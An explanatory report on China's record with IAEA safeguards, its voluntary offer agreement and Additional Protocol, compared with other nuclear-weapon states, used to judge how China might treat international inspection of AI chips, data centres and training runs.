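# China's record with IAEA safeguards and arms-control verification as a guide to its stance on AI inspection

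## What arms-control inspection is and what inspecting AI would mean

Arms-control verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement about weapons. China has dealt with it since 1984, when it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material. Since then China has let foreign inspectors into some places, restricted them in others and refused a few kinds of visit. Researchers, some of them Chinese, are now working out how states could check each other's work on artificial intelligence in a similar way. No treaty yet provides for AI inspectors, so China's treatment of other inspectors is some of the little hard evidence on how it would treat AI inspectors.

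### The steps of verification

Most agreements start with a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials or activities the agreement covers. Monitoring continues between inspections, using equipment such as cameras and seals at a reactor or seismometers that detect underground explosions. Inspectors visit the sites and compare what they find with the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows this pattern closely. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), members declare their military and industrial sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects them to check the declarations. Designated laboratories analyse samples off-site.

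The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and they work like an audit. A plant operator reports how much uranium or plutonium came in, went out and remains, and inspectors measure some of it. An unexplained gap may mean that someone has diverted material to weapons.

In the last step, governments judge whether a country has kept its obligations. At the IAEA, a board of 35 member states makes this judgement, so politics plays a part however good the measurements are.

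Agreements also differ in who does the inspecting. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reviews 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Most of China's record is with such institutions. If a deal between Beijing and Washington alone followed the historical pattern, the two rivals would inspect each other, which is harder to accept.

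### A ladder of intrusiveness

Access is more intrusive the less say the inspected state has over where inspectors go and the less warning it gets. The AI column below gives the nearest equivalents in current proposals.

| Kind of access | Who picks the place | Arms-control example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reports | The state itself | Declarations of chemical plants | A register of chips and large data centres |
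| Remote sensors | Both sides, in advance | IAEA cameras and seals; seismic stations | Cameras, power meters, devices on network cables |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors, from sites the state has declared | OPCW visits to chemical industry | Visits to declared data centres |
| Visits to sites the inspectors choose | The inspectorate | Complementary access under the Additional Protocol | A visit to an undeclared building with an unexplained power supply |
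| Challenge inspection | Another state | Chemical Weapons Convention | A visit to a suspected hidden cluster, at a rival's request |

The Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, after the agency had failed to notice Iraq's secret weapons programme while inspecting the sites Iraq declared. The protocol widens what a state reports and, in the standard version, where inspectors may go. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency can ask to visit any location it specifies on 24 hours' notice. For certain inspections at declared nuclear facilities, it needs to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may take environmental samples and measure radiation.

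A member of the chemical weapons treaty that suspects another of violating it can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, which can cover any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Routine inspections cover only declared sites.

This ranking is rough. The Americans at Votkinsk were far more intrusive than an annual visit would be, but they monitored only one factory. Some arrangements also fall between two levels. Under a voluntary offer agreement, the kind China has with the IAEA, a state with nuclear weapons lists civil plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect, but only from that list.

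National technical means are a state's own intelligence tools, mainly satellites, which it can use without being given any access. Several US-Soviet treaties made this spying legitimate by committing each side not to interfere with the other's satellites. Inspectors on the ground then had to check only what the satellites could not.

### Managed access

An inspector inside a weapons plant may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. The usual remedy is managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect those secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The chemical weapons treaty has the most detailed version, set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence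 of listed chemicals. It may also have the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The host may not use these rights to conceal a violation, and it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is not being used to break the treaty, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from a doorway.

The annex also limits how long a host can delay access. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the team there within 36 hours of arrival, and the two sides then have up to 72 hours to settle the boundary. Access must begin within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the team's landing. Meanwhile, the inspectors log vehicles leaving the site and can sample air and soil around its edge. Chemicals often leave traces for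 days, so this delay is tolerable, but it would be a serious weakness in an inspection of computer records, which an operator can delete in minutes.

The United States, like China, wants limits on what inspectors can search and see. The annex takes account of constitutional limits on searches, a U.S. concern. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the set of papers sent to the Senate with the U.S. Additional Protocol, includes a side arrangement on protecting sensitive information.

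### Why five states have different nuclear duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and checking whether a state that already has bombs is diverting civil uranium to make more does little to serve that purpose.

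Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, objected that inspection would burden their nuclear companies while competitors in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states escaped it. Voluntary offer agreements were largely a response to that complaint, so China mostly chooses which IAEA inspections to accept. Its decision to open some facilities shows some willingness to be inspected, since nobody forced it to, but it was free to open only those where inspection would do it little harm.

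### What AI inspectors would look at

AI inspection means checks by foreign or international inspectors on chips, data centres, training records or models. Most proposals begin with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, while code can be copied in seconds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its terms are strict because it is meant to halt work towards AI smarter than humans at everything. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and puts runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under monitoring. It also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth, outside monitored facilities.

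**Declarations.** A state would report its AI chips and large data centres, and other states would want to know whether the list was complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably spot data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The paper cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked for large, visible sites, so a determined intelligence service would do better. Still, other states could already check a declaration of China's biggest data centres without China's help, but they probably could not rule out a hidden cluster of a few hundred chips.

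Inspectors visiting data centres would count the chips, check them against the declaration and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that this could start immediately if inspectors were allowed in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms for readiness and also put physical inspection among those deployable now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established and invasive mainly during setup.

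Counting chips reveals little about what they compute. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that visits would probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Managed access is also harder in a data centre. A chemical plant can log off its computers and cover them during an inspection, but a data centre's computers are what inspectors need to examine.

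To audit a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would choose part of the run, repeat the training and check whether the result matched the saved copy. Ansari classes this method as needing research and development. The rerun would also need a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

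Engineers are building parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers fingerprinting the traffic on the cable that links a data centre to the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to examine each chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a separate testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The pilot is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an interest in the field's success.

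Interviews need no new technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their draft would restrict, few enough to make interviewing worthwhile. The obstacle is that employees may not be able to speak freely. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government intent on cheating could block its engineers from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person meetings.

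**Tests of models.** A state might want to test a rival's model, for example to see whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties: confirming that the model tested is the one in use, protecting each side's secrets during the test, and designing tests that give meaningful results. Secure areas on existing chips, which run only code that both sides have approved, could help with the first two, but they may not withstand a state that has physical possession of the chip and years to attack it.

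**Reporting built into chips.** A chip can help prove where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a fast enough reply means the chip is near the server. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A tamper-resistant counter that records how much computing a chip has done is much further off. It would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

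The readiness of location tracking is now a commercial dispute as well. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in November 2026, would require ways to detect the smuggling of AI chips to China. The version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) lists periodic on-site audits as one option. The American chip industry's association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsors the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

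The methods that intrude least on a rival's secrets mostly do not work yet. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters and proof of training, are the least mature. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western authors, also describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. If a serious agreement came soon, it would therefore depend on people inspecting data centres in person, the kind of checking on which China has the longest record.

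Inspectors would find it harder to judge AI than the weapons covered by older regimes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold.

### Four questions for every case

"China accepted inspection" can describe very different bargains. Four questions separate them.

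1. Who chooses the site? A state that writes the list can leave off whatever it most wants to hide. It gives up much more when inspectors may name a place that is not on the list.
2. What is exempt? The Non-Proliferation Treaty spares the five states' military programmes entirely, while the chemical weapons treaty lets a host cover things up but not close a whole site. In AI, a broad exemption for national security could take in many of the most important data centres in either country.
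3. Who can trigger a visit? It may be a calendar, the inspectorate or a rival government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspect has a great power behind it, and they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger a visit automatically. China is itself a great power, so the problem applies to it directly.
4. Do rivals bear the same duty? Soviet inspectors stood outside a plant in Utah while Americans stood outside Votkinsk. When China refuses a check that the United States has accepted, the refusal says more about China's attitude to inspection than when Washington has refused the same check.

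## Opening chosen civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, 1984 to today

China spent two decades opposing the non-proliferation system. It tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, Beijing refused to sign, denouncing it as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their nuclear monopoly. Taiwan's government held China's seat at the IAEA until the end of 1971, when the agency recognised Beijing instead. The People's Republic then waited another twelve years to join.

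China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, according to the agency's record of China's legal commitments. Inspections of its existing plants required a separate safeguards agreement. On 24 September 1985 a Chinese delegate, Zhou Ping, told the agency's annual conference that China would place some of its civil plants under safeguards "at an appropriate time". Zhou did not name the plants. The offer surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Inspectors had first visited a Soviet plant the month before, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not opened any plants to them.

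After three years of negotiations, China and the IAEA signed an agreement on 20 September 1988, and it took effect on 18 September 1989. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in March 1992, according to a treaty list from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so it had accepted inspectors two and a half years earlier. This supports the view that China came to accept nonproliferation rules gradually. The treaty added no inspections in China, but it required China to insist on safeguards when selling nuclear material or equipment to countries without nuclear weapons. Until then, China had only declared this as its policy.

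### What China stood to gain

Countries that sold reactors and nuclear fuel wanted assurance that their goods would not end up in a weapons programme. China offered some assurance in the preamble to the 1988 agreement, declaring that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes (IAEA, *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988*, 1989, in Spanish).

The timing also suggests that China had trade in mind. In July 1985, two months before Zhou's speech, President Reagan sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with China. Many in Congress suspected China of helping Pakistan develop a nuclear bomb, and Congress attached conditions that kept American companies from selling reactors to China until 1998. China bought reactors from other countries instead. Work began on two French reactors at Daya Bay, near Hong Kong, in 1987, and Canada and Russia sold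 China reactors in the 1990s. Safeguards still featured in such deals when the European Commission (2004) proposed a draft nuclear cooperation agreement with China in which both sides reaffirmed their support for the IAEA system.

Membership has also brought China technical help. As of 2023, China was taking part in 93 of the agency's technical cooperation projects and 49 of its coordinated research projects, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA strengthens cooperation with China*.

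When China made the offer, it was already negotiating to buy reactors for Daya Bay, and the Soviet inspection had just left it as the last holdout among the five nuclear-weapon states. Both considerations probably influenced the decision, but the evidence doesn't prove that China opened plants in order to buy reactors. Neither consideration required it to open very much.

Under Article 22 of the 1988 agreement, if another agreement, such as one with a supplier, calls for safeguards on particular nuclear material in China, China can ask the IAEA to provide them. The agency then safeguards either that material or other material of the same quantity and composition. A supplier knows that inspectors are watching an equivalent amount of uranium in China, though not necessarily the uranium it sold. If either side ends the 1988 agreement, China can ask for new arrangements that keep this material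 under safeguards.

### How the 1988 agreement works

China gives the IAEA a list of peaceful nuclear facilities. It decides which facilities to list and may add or remove them at will, provided it follows the agreement's procedures. From time to time, the agency selects facilities from the list and notifies China. A facility counts as selected once China receives the notice, so the agency does not need China's consent to each choice.

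Once a plant is selected, the IAEA audits it in the usual way. China gives the agency its accounts of the nuclear material and the plant details relevant to safeguarding it. For each accounting area, the inspectors calculate how much material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error. The agreement also directs them to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle where material is closest to being usable in a weapon.

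Several clauses protect Chinese secrets:

- The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it may publish summary figures on the safeguarded material only if China agrees.
- If China considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, agency staff must study the documents in China, and China need not hand them over as long as the staff can easily look at them again.
- China can reject any inspector, either at nomination or later. If repeated rejections obstruct the inspections, the agency's director general refers the matter to its board.

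States without nuclear weapons have similar rights over inspectors and sensitive designs, so most of this is ordinary practice. The rule on documents would also work well for AI, because a developer could let inspectors study its training records on its own premises.

China's right to withdraw material is much more unusual. Under Article 12, China notifies the IAEA that it is withdrawing material from a selected plant, and safeguards on that material end. China does not have to give a reason, and the article does not limit what it does with the material next, although its promises to suppliers still apply to imported material. Inspection therefore has a narrower purpose in China than in Japan, where inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to a bomb. In China they check only that no significant quantity has left a selected plant except as the agreement allows, which mostly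 means with notice to the IAEA.

If the agency's board concludes that inspectors cannot verify even this, it can call on China to fix the problem. If China does not do so within a reasonable time, the board can report it under the IAEA's statute, which provides for referral to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. China can also leave the agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the agency, it judges that the agreement no longer serves its purposes.

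Safeguards do not cover China's military sites or any civil plant that China leaves off the list. Material at listed plants that the IAEA has not selected is not under safeguards either. China's Additional Protocol, in force since 2002, widened what China reports but did not give inspectors complementary access.

### Thirty plants on the list, two under safeguards

In April 2026 China told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had submitted 30 facilities for safeguards. They include pressurised water reactors (the most common type of power reactor), a heavy water reactor, research reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, an enrichment plant and a nuclear fuel production line, according to *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

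The IAEA applies safeguards at only two of these plants. Its list for 2023, in an annex to its annual report, names the HTR-PM, an experimental type of power reactor in Shandong province, and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. The list for 2024, published in July 2025, again shows one power reactor and one enrichment plant, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*. The numbers were the same in 2022.

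China has offered 30 plants and the IAEA inspects two, but the agreement leaves the selection to the IAEA, which has good reasons to select few. The agency has to cover the whole world. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and only ten of those facilities were in the five nuclear-weapon states. An inspector sent to a power reactor in China, which already has nuclear weapons, is not available to check a country that might be building its first one. The agency also pays its own costs, including any extra samples and measurements its inspectors request. The preamble to China's agreement states that the money and other resources spent on it should not exceed what its purpose requires.

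The United States has made all its civil plants eligible for IAEA inspection, including more than 90 power reactors, but in 2024 the agency selected only one storage site, so China would probably not get many more plants inspected by lengthening its list. Most of the gap between the 30 plants on that list and the two inspected therefore reflects the agency's budget and priorities.

China chooses which facilities to list, and it probably leaves out many of its power reactors. It has about 60 in operation, while the list has 30 facilities, including research reactors and fuel plants. The exact share is hard to work out because the IAEA sometimes counts two neighbouring reactors as one facility. The categories in China's report include no reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and no fast reactors, which can breed more plutonium. These are the civil plants that other governments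 would most like to see on the list. The report gives only examples, however, so the list may include types of facility it doesn't mention.

Chinese officials have not always made clear that the offer was partial. Zhou spoke in 1985 of "some" civil installations, but a later account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the offer covered "its civilian nuclear facilities".

China may also influence which plants the agency selects. Wang, Doo and colleagues, a group of Chinese engineers and IAEA staff, report in *Implementation of Safeguards Measures at the High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Pebble-Bed Module* that the HTR-PM went onto the eligible list and that the agency designated it in September 2017. In *High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, Miao, a Chinese nuclear scientist, describes the reactor as one that China had offered for safeguards. That sounds like a joint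 decision, and it suited both sides because the IAEA had never safeguarded such a reactor and China hoped to export the design. The Shaanxi plant also has a foreign connection, since Russia supplied the centrifuges that enrich its uranium.

Listing a plant can deter cheating even if the agency does not select it for inspection, because the operator knows it might be chosen next year. The agency can therefore deter cheating at many sites while inspecting only a few. The same approach could work for data centres, but it would be much weaker if a government had China's right to edit the list, because it could remove a site just as inspectors became interested in it.

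### What the other four nuclear-weapon states offer

Each of the five has a voluntary offer agreement, but the offers differ considerably. The table combines China's own report with the two Hiroshima surveys: the 2026 edition and Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

| State | Civil plants the IAEA may choose from | Plants under safeguards in 2024 |
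|---|---|---|
| China | 30 listed by China (2026 figure) | 2: a power reactor and an enrichment plant |
| France | 17 | 3: fuel fabrication, reprocessing and enrichment plants |
| Russia | A limited selection | 1: a storage site |
| United Kingdom | All, apart from national-security exclusions | 3: an enrichment plant and two storage sites |
| United States | All | 1: a storage site |

The middle column is a better guide to each government's attitude than the number of plants under safeguards, because the IAEA chose those plants. China has more plants under safeguards than the United States or Russia, but the middle column shows that the United Kingdom and the United States have given up far more control over where inspectors may go. Hiroshima for Global Peace identifies China and Russia as the two states where safeguards have been more limited.

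Like China, France opens only a limited set of plants to the IAEA, so in this respect the two countries are closer than the table suggests. But France's set includes the reprocessing plant at La Hague, one of the country's most sensitive civil plants. European Union inspectors also check every French facility that holds civil nuclear material. China has no such regional inspectorate, so a Chinese plant that the IAEA does not select gets no international inspection.

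The countries also differ in how much they disclose about the visits. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states. The French authorities reported 10 visits and 61 person-days of inspection in 2024, and Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 inspections for the same year. The safeguards section of China's 2026 report gives the number of plants China had submitted but not the number of inspections. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often inspectors go to Shandong or Shaanxi, or how long they stay.

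States without nuclear weapons accept far broader safeguards than even Britain and the United States have offered. In 2023 the IAEA had 126 facilities under safeguards in Japan and 65 in Germany, counting planned and closed ones. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, had 16. It agreed to safeguards on the plants it designated as civil in exchange for access to foreign nuclear trade. China made a similar deal in the 1980s on easier terms, because the treaty already recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state when most of its suppliers were signing contracts.

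The United States has accepted a broader safeguards obligation than China, so China cannot explain the limits on its list of plants by pointing to a rival's refusal. It can reply that the American offer has imposed little burden in practice, since only one storage site is under safeguards, and that no nuclear-weapon state has let the IAEA check its weapons programme.

### What the IAEA concludes each year

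The agency publishes a conclusion for every state with a safeguards agreement, and China's is the same as that of the other four nuclear-weapon states. For 2023, the IAEA (2024) found no sign that anyone had removed safeguarded material without declaring it. It concluded that the material in selected facilities had either "remained in peaceful activities" or left safeguards as the agreements allow. The conclusion for 2024 used the same wording.

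China has thus kept a clean record since the IAEA began stating its conclusions in this form, but the statement applies to only two plants. It does not cover the other 28 on China's list, China's other civil plants or its military programme, and it does not show whether China has undeclared material anywhere. The phrase about withdrawal also means that China could lawfully take uranium out of safeguards, use it for any purpose and still receive a favourable conclusion.

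In its statement for 2022, the agency reported no such withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. It left China and the United States off that list, which implies that material left safeguards in at least one of them. Such a withdrawal can be routine. An enrichment plant ships enriched uranium to fuel factories, and if the factory is not a selected facility, an ordinary delivery takes the uranium out of safeguards and the agency stops tracking it.

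States without nuclear weapons can receive a much stronger conclusion. In 2024 the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This broader conclusion requires the agency to find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The total was again 75 for 2025, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), made to the agency's board. China could not receive this conclusion under its present agreement, however well it behaved, because its weapons programme is lawful and closed to inspectors.

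A body that inspected AI could run into the same problem of scope. If inspectors visited two declared data centres and found nothing wrong, governments would be tempted to announce that China, or the United States, was complying with the agreement, even though the inspectors had established this only for those two sites.

### What Chinese engineers learned from the HTR-PM

The best-documented case of practical cooperation is the HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in Shandong. It entered commercial operation in December 2023, and each of its two reactors holds more than 400,000 fuel balls, called pebbles, according to *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* (2023). Each pebble is 6 centimetres across and contains uranium in tiny coated particles.

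Safeguards depend on counting nuclear material, and the HTR-PM's fuel pebbles are very hard to count. A conventional reactor contains a few hundred fuel assemblies at most. Each has a serial number, and operators usually open the reactor only every year or two, so an inspector can check the assemblies one by one. In the HTR-PM, pebbles flow through the reactor continuously. *Safeguard challenges and consideration on nuclear safeguards for HTR-PM*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, explains that the plant's designer and operator concluded it was difficult to trace a pebble once it was inside or to measure how much of its fuel had been used. The designer and operator proposed dividing the plant's nuclear material accounts into separate parts and estimating the fuel use. They also argued that the pebbles would be unattractive to anyone who wanted a bomb, because the coated fuel particles are so hard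 to reprocess. That argument is reasonable, but the designer and operator had an interest in light inspection.

Miao examined what inspecting the plant would involve. New fuel arrives in cylinders, so the accounts must record the number of pebbles and the weight of uranium in each batch, and inspectors should consider how many pebbles each cylinder holds when they take samples. Broken pebbles and faulty counters would be rare, but small errors could add up, and the plant would need a rule for when to correct its books. Miao also found a possible loophole. The plant handles graphite balls that contain no fuel, and it might leave them out of its nuclear records. If a radiation monitor failed, someone could remove fuel by mixing it with these balls.

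The IAEA designated the reactor in 2017, when its design was complete and construction was nearly finished. Wang and colleagues report that this timing caused difficulties for both the operators and the agency. China agreed to develop and test the safeguards with the IAEA. The team also identified design changes that would make inspection easier, but proposed them for reactors that China might export. In its 2026 report, China's government presents the resulting safeguards scheme as a contribution to the agency's capabilities.

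China had a commercial reason to cooperate so closely. Most potential buyers of the reactor do not have nuclear weapons and must put all their nuclear material under safeguards, so a design that the IAEA could not inspect would be hard to sell. The case is stronger evidence that Chinese engineers can work productively with inspectors than that Beijing welcomes inspection for its own sake. It also supports planning AI inspection early. Builders can fit meters and network monitors into a new data centre fairly easily, but adding them to a finished one may mean interrupting its work and opening equipment that the owner would prefer to keep closed.

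The cooperation extends beyond this reactor. China joined the IAEA's support programme for safeguards research in 2007 and has worked on the uncertainty in measurements of nuclear material, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese laboratories analyse samples for the agency, and China's atomic energy authority runs a joint training centre with it. Many other countries support the agency in similar ways, and 24 took part in the research programme in 2024 and 2025. This work has given China a group of specialists who know first-hand how international inspectors measure, sample and account for nuclear material.

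## The Additional Protocol and the plutonium declarations

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA visited regularly. Its inspectors had gone only to the buildings where Iraq declared nuclear material, and the weapons work was in others. Soon afterwards, the agency's samples from North Korea pointed to more plutonium than the government had admitted. The IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared material and activities as well as audit the declared ones. It could do part of this under existing agreements but needed new legal powers for the rest, which the standard Additional Protocol supplied.

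### What the standard protocol requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige anyone to sign an Additional Protocol. But a state that already has safeguards on all its nuclear material must, if it signs one, accept every measure in the standard text, according to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. It then has to report on:

- research on producing or processing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years
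- the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site, with maps
- workshops that make specialised equipment, such as parts for centrifuges
- uranium mines, and large quantities of uranium or thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel
- certain nuclear material exempt from ordinary safeguards, and some waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium
- exports of listed equipment and materials and, if the agency asks, imports.

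A country that wants a secret bomb has to do research and buy equipment long before it has enriched uranium to hide. According to the American government's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the wider reports make these early stages much harder to conceal, partly because the agency can compare the reports with information from other states. Complementary access then lets inspectors check on site whether the reports are true and complete.

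The IAEA's board let each of the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of the Additional Protocol's measures to adopt. The protocol was meant to uncover secret programmes in countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The U.S. Senate noted that the United States had no obligation to join.

### What China agreed to report

China said in a paper published by the United Nations (2000) that it took an active part in negotiating the standard text of the Additional Protocol from 1993. It signed its own protocol on 31 December 1998, according to the IAEA, and the protocol took effect on 28 March 2002. China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010).

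*A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009), written for Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compared the five texts article by article. It found that China had removed Articles 4 to 9, which cover complementary access, managed access and environmental sampling over wide areas. This confirms Hiroshima for Global Peace's statement that China's protocol has no provision for complementary access. China also removed Article 10, under which the agency tells a state about its activities and conclusions there.

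China reports only on what it does for or with countries without nuclear weapons. These reports cover the manufacture of specialised equipment, mining, trade in raw uranium and thorium, exempt material, waste, exports of listed equipment and ten-year plans. They leave out government-funded research that uses no nuclear material, and China provides information about other joint research only if the agency asks. The reports also do not describe the buildings on China's nuclear sites, the kind of information that might have raised questions about Tuwaitha. Uribe and colleagues add that China dropped the clause letting the agency ask it to confirm imports of listed equipment, although their summary table does not show this. China kept the standard timetable, so reports on equipment exports are due every quarter and most others once a year.

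The IAEA can use these reports to look for weapons programmes elsewhere. If a Chinese company sells reactor parts to another country, China tells the agency what it shipped, how much and to whom. The agency can then check whether the buyer reported the same shipment and ask questions if it didn't. In 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China in 1991 without declaring them. A report from China could have exposed the purchase twelve years earlier.

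Uribe and colleagues consider much of the information from China and Russia repetitive, because buyers with their own protocols report the same trade. But the IAEA needs both reports to compare them, and the seller's report is most useful when the buyer has no protocol in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so the agency has to rely more on what Iran's suppliers report.

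China had already promised some of these reports before it signed the protocol. In a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991), China offered information on its trade in nuclear material, and in 1993 it extended the offer to exports of nuclear equipment. The protocol made some of this voluntary reporting a legal duty and added subjects such as mining and manufacturing.

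### How the five protocols differ

The table draws on Uribe and colleagues, Hiroshima for Global Peace, and the Russian text, *Дополнительный протокол между Российской Федерацией и Международным агентством по атомной энергии*. "Joint" means a state reports only on activities it carries out for or with countries without nuclear weapons.

| Provision | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
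|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2009 | April 2004 | April 2004 | October 2007 | March 2002 |
| Government-funded research without nuclear material | All civil | Joint | Joint | Joint | No |
| Buildings on nuclear sites | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Exempt nuclear material | Yes | Joint | No | No | Joint |
| Ten-year plans | Yes | Joint | Joint | No | Joint |
| Added national-security exemption | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
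| Complementary access | Yes | Limited | Limited | No | No |
| Wide-area sampling | Yes | Only to help detect activities in states without nuclear weapons | No | No | No |

The United States accepted the whole standard text but added an exemption for activities of "direct national security significance". It can invoke the exemption without giving the IAEA a reason, and Uribe and colleagues point out that in theory it could block complementary access altogether. But the United States was also the first nuclear-weapon state to host a complementary access visit. Britain and France also allow some visits, though their reports are nearly as narrow as China's.

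Russia's protocol is the closest to China's. It exempts anything that might harm Russia's security or national interests, and Russia has to clarify its reports only as far as this helps safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. But Russia does report joint government-funded research, and it promises to confirm imports of listed equipment within 60 days of a request. India's protocol, in force since 2014, also provides for reports but not for complementary access.

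China's lead over the others in bringing an Additional Protocol into force is less impressive than it looks. Uribe and colleagues suggest that the United States took so long partly because it had to prepare its laboratories for visits, which China did not have to do. But Russia, which also had no visits to prepare for, brought its protocol into force more than five years after China.

### The plutonium declarations

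In late 1997 China also told the IAEA that it would follow common guidelines on managing its own plutonium, as did Belgium, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency published their letters as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. Each country was to publish a yearly figure for its separated civil plutonium, meaning plutonium that a reprocessing plant has extracted from used reactor fuel. This material is much easier to use in a bomb than plutonium still inside the fuel.

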